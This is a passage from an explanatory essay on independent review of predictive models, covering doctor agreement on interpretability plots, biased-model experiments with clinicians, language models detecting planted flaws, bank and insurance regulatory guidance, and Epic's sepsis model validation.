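where $D_o$ is how often two doctors disagree about the same plot, and $D_e$ is how often they would disagree if the same votes fell on the plots at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this study it was 0.01, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.10. The table shows what alpha would be for some invented votes by twelve doctors on eight plots.

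| Invented votes | Pairs of doctors who disagree | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Every plot splits the doctors 11 to 1 (four kept, four rejected) | 17% | 0.67 |
| Every plot splits them 9 to 3 (four kept, four rejected) | 41% | 0.19 |
| Every plot splits them 6 to 6 | 55% | −0.08 |
| Six doctors keep everything, six reject the four contradictory plots | 27% | 0.28 |
| Ten doctors keep everything, two reject the four contradictory plots | 15% | 0.02 |

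The last row shows that alpha can be close to zero even when most pairs of doctors agree. If nearly all the votes are "keep", random votes would agree nearly as often.

Hegselmann and colleagues had expected low agreement among the doctors because the question left much room for interpretation. They think the doctors applied different standards. Some kept many plots and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge.

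The last two rows of the table simplify this explanation. If half the doctors had followed each policy, alpha would have been about 0.28, well above the confidence interval. Alpha falls to the observed level only if almost all the doctors were lenient, in which case most of them accepted the contradictory plots. Otherwise, they must also have disagreed about which plots contradict medical knowledge. This seems quite possible, since the team that selected the plots also had trouble deciding this, especially for pairs of inputs.

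The study design probably made agreement harder. The doctors had to say whether they would include a plot "for in-hospital mortality prediction", but nobody told them what decision the prediction would inform. A doctor could reasonably keep the asthma rule for predicting deaths in hospital and reject it for deciding who goes home. The researchers also simplified the plots by leaving out the patient histograms and confidence intervals that a reviewer needs to recognise noise.

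The study was also limited because all twelve doctors came from one department, the researchers wrote the questionnaire themselves, and it was in English although the doctors spoke German. Agreement also does not measure accuracy, since the twelve doctors could all approve the asthma rule and be wrong.

Clinicians can agree about explanations when the question is easier. In a pilot study in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten clinicians rated how clear and useful several kinds of explanation were, and alpha was 0.71. These ratings did not require them to decide whether a relationship was false.

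### Clinicians using a biased model

In a much larger experiment, published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested people who were using a model rather than reviewing it. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including their chest X-rays. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without a model, they were right 73.0% of the time.

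The clinicians then saw predictions from a standard model for some patients and from deliberately biased models for others. One biased model, described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, such as areas of low bone density in patients over 80. The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points.

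| Predictions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps appeared to undo about two points of the harm from biased predictions, but this difference was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2 points). They may have made the harm slightly worse or undone more than half of it. The experiment is good evidence that the heatmaps did not solve the problem, but it does not rule out that they helped.

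These results do not show that a reviewer would miss the same flaw before the model went into use. Each clinician saw only three biased predictions, each while diagnosing a patient. A reviewer can compare hundreds of predictions, notice that the model predicts pneumonia for nearly everyone over 80, and edit the age in a record to see whether the prediction changes.

Reviewers probably have the same difficulty interpreting a heatmap as clinicians do, since both have to realise that a bright area over the bones is a reason to distrust the prediction. The experiment also suggests that a hospital should not rely on the model's users to catch errors that the review missed.

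Other studies of clinicians had more favourable or neutral results. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* cites an experiment by Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists found lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the model's predictions came with heatmaps. The paper argues that explanations can help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, even if they do not reliably reveal spurious cues. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with a model's predictions and 88.5% with heatmaps as well, though the gain from adding heatmaps was not significant.

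### Language models as reviewers

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 tested whether language models could find planted flaws. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes a reviewer for image models built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. The reviewer proposes a feature that the image model may rely on, then generates and edits images to test that hypothesis. If the resulting description fails to predict the image model's scores on new images, the reviewer tries again.

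The researchers tested the agent on 130 image models, each with a planted dependence. One bird detector, for example, gave lower scores to birds that were not on a beach. Repeated checking improved the agent's descriptions, but they were less accurate for counterintuitive dependences, such as an apron detector that responded more strongly when a man wore the apron than when a woman did. Li and colleagues think the likely reason is confirmation bias, in which the language model's expectations limit the guesses it tries. But the program that generates the agent's test images may also draw unusual scenes less well, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

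Ten more image models each had two planted dependences. When a model needed both features for a high score, the agent identified both in four out of five models. When either feature was enough, it identified both in only one out of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. People may make the same mistake, since the pneumonia team found the asthma error but missed the one for chest pain.

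*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can recognise a badly designed experiment. It paired descriptions of 1,858 experiments from published machine-learning papers with copies that each had one added flaw, typically made by changing about 2% of the text. Some flaws let test data leak into training, and others changed two things at once, so nobody could tell which had caused the result. The models had to choose the sounder version in each pair.

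Every pair appeared twice, in opposite orders, and a model got credit only if it chose the original both times. Guessing would score 25%, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. The older Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of single presentations but in both orders for only 43% of pairs, so its choice often depended on which version came first.

These scores may understate the models' ability, because the researchers had removed pairs that some models found easy. Their human checkers also judged only about 86% of the pairs valid, so even a perfect reviewer would probably score below 100%.

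Finding an error in a whole paper is harder than comparing two short descriptions. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and the best system reported 27% of the errors. Many of the errors it failed to report were inconsistent numbers or reversed cause and effect. It noted others in its log but left them out of the final review. The system used a small language model with 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do.

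The wording of the question also matters. *FLAWS* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 did poorly at finding flaws in 13 papers when asked to "review the paper", but did better when asked to look for errors. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, six newer models correctly answered 51.0% of questions about the effects of inputs when the questions used statistical terms, but 32.8% when they used business language. Giving the models fitted curves raised these scores to 70.8% and 65.1%, which narrowed the gap.

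### How reviewers misjudge a pattern

Reviewers can usually think of a reason for a pattern once they have seen it, so it helps to write down the expected relationships first. Ebadian and colleagues give an example from a language model. When the model was given the original experiment first, its output stated that the flawed version's exclusion of failed cases "raises a red flag". When it was given the flawed version first, its output stated that the same exclusion solved the problem perfectly. The experiments with people did not measure how often explanations thought up afterwards are wrong.

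People also tend to trust a model more when its explanation looks sensible. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes an experiment in which Lakkaraju and Bastani gave some participants a misleading explanation of a bad model, which listed acceptable inputs, such as earlier time in prison, that the model had not used. The 41 participants were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model with this explanation as without one. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues of more than 1,500 people, who accepted a model's recommendations more often when each came with an explanation, even if the recommendation was wrong.

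Explanations can also lower trust, as they should when they reveal a flaw. *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* mentions a test in which significantly fewer people trusted a biased husky-wolf classifier after an explanation highlighted the bias. But uninformative explanations may be worse than none. In experiments with 1,150 online participants, *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) found that they made people worse at predicting what a classifier would do.

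Reviewers can also reject a surprising relationship that is true. The stricter doctors in Münster, who kept only plots that matched their medical knowledge, would have protected patients from the asthma rule. But they might also have deleted the sepsis model's finding that risk is lowest at a breathing rate below the official norm. Some language models that Ebadian and colleagues tested made a similar mistake, favoring a flawed design because it followed common practice.

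To measure this error, researchers need surprising relationships that they know to be true. They could generate artificial outcomes from a formula that includes an odd effect, much as Chang and colleagues did with a smooth blood-pressure curve, and then count how often reviewers delete the effect. None of the experiments described here tested reviewers this way.

### Running a review panel

Warning reviewers that the model may be flawed has more direct support than any other precaution. In the experiment by Adebayo and colleagues, only people who had been warned rejected the flawed network. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which people classified tissue samples for invented diseases with help from a biased AI. Warnings reduced how much of the AI's bias they adopted. In both studies, people judged or used a model only for a short time, so the effect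 of warnings on a long review is unknown.

The members of a panel should also record their judgements separately before they discuss them. The disagreement in Münster was visible only because each doctor answered alone, and a meeting might have hidden it behind a single verdict. It also makes sense to give each member the curves in a different order, because first impressions can affect later judgements. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, reports that people who saw an AI's strengths early made significantly more errors later. None of these studies tested whether separate judgements or varied orders help a panel find more false relationships.

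Separate lists also allow a rough estimate of how many flaws everyone missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws, another finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the flaws the first one found, so the 10 on the second list are perhaps half of a total of 20. Together the reviewers found 16, leaving about 4. This estimate assumes that all flaws are equally hard to find, and it is too low if some are hard for everyone.

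Another rule is to state in advance the criteria for rejecting a curve. For the pneumonia model, one criterion could be to reject any curve that lowers a patient's predicted risk because of care the patient would not get at home. Stated criteria address the different standards that Hegselmann and colleagues blame for the disagreement, but they did not repeat the study with such criteria. The finding that language models do better with specific questions is encouraging, though it may not apply to doctors.

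The organisers of a review can test how well reviewers find errors by planting flaws in a copy of the model, for example by reversing the effect of a few inputs. The test must also include unaltered curves, because a reviewer who rejects everything will find every flaw. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful design. The study planted 357 errors of four types and three levels of severity in 30 scientific papers, and also counted the false alarms that twelve AI reviewers raised on clean copies.

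Measuring a panel's detection rate precisely would take many planted flaws. If reviewers find 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than real ones, which would inflate the measured rate. The method works for comparing language models, but it is untested as a way to check a panel of doctors before they approve a model.

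## Independent review before a model is used

Developers know the data best and can run most of the checks described so far themselves. An independent review adds people who did not build the model and can require changes or stop its use. American bank regulators have published guidance on such reviews since 2011. Insurance regulators can refuse to approve prices based on a model they find unsound. In medicine, outside researchers have often tested a model only after hospitals had started using it.

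### What independence adds

Outsiders may question an assumption that the developers share. The developers of the health-cost algorithm treated cost as a measure of need, and their own tests could not show whether that choice was sound. Obermeyer and colleagues tested it by comparing the algorithm's scores with patients' illnesses.

Suppose a model's developers and reviewers each miss 30% of its flaws. If the two groups' mistakes are unrelated, 9% of the flaws go undetected. If the reviewers have the same training as the developers and rely on the same summary of the data, they may miss the same flaws, and up to 30% go undetected.

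Outsiders also have less reason to want the model released. A developer with a deadline may accept the first plausible explanation for an odd curve. But an independent review is of little use unless the reviewers have the authority to get the model changed. Only the manufacturer could change the training label of the model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, although they were free to publish their findings.

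However, outsiders know less about how the data were produced. They may not know, for example, what the zeros in the pneumonia records mean, so they need to talk to the people who collected the data. What they can check also depends on what else they can access.

| Access | Checks it allows |
|---|---|
| Running the model | Editing inputs, tracing a curve point by point, testing on the reviewer's own cases |
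| The model's internals | Reading exact curves, computing heatmaps, testing for named concepts |
| The training data | Checking labels and missing values, predicting the site, retraining on resamples |
| Documentation | Finding out the intended use, which inputs the developers rejected and when staff recorded each value |

The NAIC, the national association of state insurance regulators, sensibly recommends in *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) that the documentation be complete enough for a qualified third party to judge whether the model suits its purpose.

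### Effective challenge in banks

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulate US banks, replaced their 2011 guidance on models on April 17, 2026. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the older idea of "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have enough standing in the organisation to get a model changed.

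A review of the asthma rule could fail if the reviewer lacked knowledge, independence or authority. A statistician might not know that asthma is dangerous for patients with pneumonia. A doctor on the development team might know this but want the project to go ahead. An outside doctor might object, but the team could be free to ignore the objection.

The regulators divide model validation into three parts. Reviewers assess conceptual soundness by examining the model's design, including its assumptions, the choice of data and the developers' judgements. Outcomes analysis compares predictions with what happened. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still works as customers, products or markets change.

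Outcomes analysis would not have exposed the asthma rule before release, for the same reason a held-out test would not. A reviewer checking conceptual soundness could notice that every patient in the data was in hospital, although the model is meant to decide who can stay at home. Monitoring would also reveal the error, but only after the hospital had sent asthmatics home and some had died.

The same thing can happen with loans, because a bank sees repayment records only for the people it lent to. Suppose its staff lend to people who have been bankrupt only if a relative guarantees the loan, and the records omit the guarantee. People who have been bankrupt may then appear to be safe borrowers, and the bank would lose money if it used a model that approved them without a guarantee.

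The guidance contains little on how to test a model's logic and does not mention spurious or causal relationships. It suggests that for some models, using interpretability measures or comparing the model with others may be more practical than evaluating the theory behind it. Comparing models is a weak way to detect spurious relationships. Logistic regression and the rule learner both associated asthma with lower risk, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Interpretability measures are more promising, provided the reviewer has written down what to expect.

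Other parts of the guidance are more useful. The regulators recommend starting with a clear statement of purpose and warn that even a sound model is risky if people misuse it. They also want more rigorous review for models that matter more to the bank. A bank generally validates a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need can use the model sooner if it takes precautions, such as limiting how staff use it. A bank that buys a model may not receive the code or data, but it is still supposed to understand the design and the development data and to check the model's performance.

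The 2026 guidance on model risk management for banks is less demanding about independence than the 2011 guidance. The law firm Orrick compares the two in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The 2011 text went into detail about separate reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. The 2026 text bases the quality of validation on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on organisational structure.

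A separate department can approve models without looking at them closely. But its independence is easier to check than its rigour, because an examiner can quickly find out whether validators report to the head of development, while judging their rigour means repeating some of their work.

The regulators also say that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or unsafe practices. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier figure of $1 billion, according to Orrick.

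The guidance does not cover generative or agentic AI. It would apply to a bank's boosted-tree model for predicting defaults, but not to a chatbot that summarises loan applications. For generative and agentic systems, the regulators refer banks to their general risk-management practices. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these systems. An OCC report quoted in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks* lists poor explainability and still-evolving validation methods among the difficulties of advanced AI.

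### Insurers and the demand for an explanation

State laws in the US generally forbid insurance rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Insurers file their rates with state regulators, who may examine the models behind them. The NAIC's 2020 white paper lists what a regulator might ask about generalised linear models (the family that includes logistic regression) used in car and home insurance. The paper is guidance and does not change any state's law.

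The white paper ranks its questions from level 1, which a regulator needs answered to begin a review, to level 4, which is for serious concerns. How the insurer handled missing data is a level 1 question. At level 2, the insurer explains how its data relate to what it is predicting. For example, if it uses theft or murder figures to predict wind damage, it should offer a rational explanation.

At level 3, the regulator can ask why an increase in each variable should raise or lower the predicted losses. The insurer's answer must go beyond showing a correlation, but it does not have to prove causation. If the insurer has no explanation, the regulator may look at the variable more closely.

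A level 4 question asks which variables the insurer tried and rejected. This matters because searching through many variables produces associations by chance. The white paper gives the example of an insurer that tests 1,000 similar variables and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, 0.001. If none of the variables had any real effect and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value that low would be

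$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

The same p-value would be much stronger evidence if the insurer had tested only that variable.

NAIC's *Appendix B-Trees* (2022) extends the questions to random forests and boosted trees, and NAIC's *Appendix B-GAM* (2023) to generalised additive models. Some states routinely ask for explanations. In a February 2024 checklist, Arizona's insurance department requests one for every variable in a model (Arizona DIFI, 2024).

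The NAIC also employs staff who review models for states that ask. According to NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force Virtual Meeting* (2025), regulators adopted a manual for this work on November 4, 2025. An August draft of the manual limited the service mainly to the 20 largest insurance groups and to vendors operating in at least ten states (NAIC, 2025). Under the draft, the staff write a technical report but do not recommend whether to accept a model, and the state decides. A state without its own modelling experts can therefore use the NAIC's, but it still needs someone who can act on a technical report.

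Industry groups opposed parts of the white paper while it was in draft. NAMIC, an insurers' trade association, argued in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that the draft would make regulators demand proof of causation or intuitiveness, which it said had no basis in law. R Street, a think tank that favours limited government, objected that the draft proposed standards no state used in its existing reviews. The adopted version does not require proof of causation or change any state's legal standards.

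Asking for an explanation makes the insurer consider each variable separately and lets an outsider ask what theft has to do with wind. It can also help a regulator explain a price rise to a customer.

Plausible explanations are easy to invent, as the jump in pneumonia risk at 67 showed. Requiring them would also let through the low risk assigned to a blood urea nitrogen of zero, which looks medically sensible. It could also rule out an odd relationship that suits the model's purpose, such as the asthma effect in an insurer's cost forecast.

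Regulators who ask for an explanation of a relationship can also ask what else should be true if the explanation is right. Suppose an insurer finds that drivers who pay for a whole year at once make fewer claims, and says this is because they are careful people. Those drivers should then still make fewer claims than others who drive the same distance. If the difference disappears, the payment method was probably a proxy for mileage. Asking for an explanation therefore seems a reasonable way to start an inquiry, but regulators should not approve a model just because the answer is plausible, or reject it just because there is none.

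### Customers classed as "unknown"

A 2025 dispute among insurance regulators shows how an explanation can be right for most people in a category and wrong for the rest. Insurers buy information about customers from outside vendors, and when a vendor returns nothing, some insurers put the customer in a class called "unknown" with its own price. Michael McKenney, a Pennsylvania regulator, told a meeting that November that customers were sometimes put in this class because a name was misspelled or the vendor's system was down. In one filing, the vendor had no score for 45% of policies.

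The August minutes, NAIC's *Casualty Actuarial and Statistical (C) Task Force* (2025), record the opposing argument. Roosevelt Mosley, an actuary whom an insurers' association had asked to speak, said that missing data can be informative, for instance when no data exist for old vehicles. He added that asking customers is expensive and that their answers may be inaccurate.

Both can be right about the same class. Suppose 80% of an insurer's "unknown" customers have old cars and cost 20% more than average, while the other 20% have misspelled names and cost the average. The model learns a price factor of

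$$0.8 \times 1.20 + 0.2 \times 1.00 = 1.16$$

so a customer with a misspelled name pays 16% too much. A held-out test would not reveal this, so a reviewer has to ask why each value is missing.

Even a factor of 1.00 may not be neutral. If half the customers with known data get a factor of 0.97 and the other half get 1.00, their average factor is 0.985. A customer with missing data who gets 1.00 pays about 1.5% more than that average.

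Pennsylvania proposed that insurers ask customers for missing information unless very few records lack it. The August minutes include a threshold of 2.5%. A Florida regulator said that asking every customer about every item was unworkable, and Missouri saw no need for the group to do more. The group ended its November meeting without a common rule.

### A sepsis model already in use

Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model in 2018 that warns hospital staff about patients at risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Outside researchers, including a team that published in 2021, later found that it often performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the model's AUC in such studies ranged from 0.47 to 0.83.

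One likely reason was that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so the model could raise its score after a doctor had already recognised the problem, which is a form of leakage.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses boosted trees, and each hospital can adjust it to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. For each system, they found the alert threshold that would catch 60% of the sepsis cases they counted.

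| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC for predictions before doctors acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for catching 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases without a usable score | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The second version did better than the first at all four, and its scores matched or exceeded most of those Epic had reported (0.83 to 0.86). *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, however, found that Epic's models generally had lower and more variable scores in outside studies than in the company's own.

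The second row of the table is a test for leakage. Wong and colleagues moved the cut-off for each sepsis patient back to the doctors' first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, if that came earlier. They counted only predictions made before the new cut-off. A model that mostly detected the doctors' suspicions should have done much worse, but the AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is good evidence that the new version does more than follow those three kinds of order. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* lists medications, procedures and nursing assessments among the model's inputs, so it could still respond to earlier signs of concern.

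The results also show why each hospital needs its own test. With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. The 60% figure excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the scores that early. If those patients are counted, the model caught about 42% of cases at Michigan (60% of the 69.9% that were not excluded).

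All four health systems were already using the new version when the researchers collected their data. This complicates the results because the study's definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, it can help a patient meet that definition. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, which suggests the effect was small. But the hospitals had already been acting on alerts from the first version, so the earlier rates may have included the same effect.

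Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital that has no such system yet can more easily run the model for a few months without showing anyone the scores, then compare them with what happened to the patients. A silent trial would still have missed the asthma rule, because it leaves treatment unchanged.

The study did not measure whether the model saved lives. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version and more than 100 healthcare organisations still using the first.

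### What the review report should contain

The people who decide whether to use a model need a report of what the reviewers examined and what remains uncertain. The table shows made-up example entries from such a report for the pneumonia model.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Help a doctor decide, when an adult with pneumonia arrives, whether the patient can go home |
| Access | The model, its training records and the developers' notes, but no records of treatment |
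| Relationships checked | All 46 curves and 10 pairs, against a list that three doctors wrote before seeing them. Asthma, chronic lung disease and chest pain lower the risk, contrary to the list |
| Tests run | Retraining on 100 resamples left all three effects in place. AUC at a second hospital was 0.84, but staff there also treat asthmatics aggressively |
| Not tested | Accuracy for patients treated at home, because the records contain none |
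| Unresolved surprises | Risk jumps at age 86 and levels off above 100 |
| Limits on use | No score for patients with any of the three conditions, or before blood results arrive |
| Triggers for a new review | Retraining, use at another hospital, or a change in treatment policy or in how staff record missing values |

The "not tested" entry is easy to leave out, but without it readers cannot tell a relationship that passed from one that nobody examined. It is the most serious entry in this example because the model is meant to identify patients who can be treated at home. The people deciding whether to use the model might reasonably insist on seeing data from such patients first.

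The software should enforce the limits on use where it can. If doctors have to remember which patients the model is wrong about, some will follow the score anyway, as clinicians did with the biased predictions in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues. The report should also record how the developers answered each objection and, if any objection remained, who approved the model.

Triggers for a new review work best when they are too specific to argue about. Suppose the reviewers expect 6 of the first 200 patients sent home, or 3%, to need hospital care within a week. They could require a new review if the number reaches 12, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 3%. Someone also has to be responsible for counting these patients and for suspending the model during the review.
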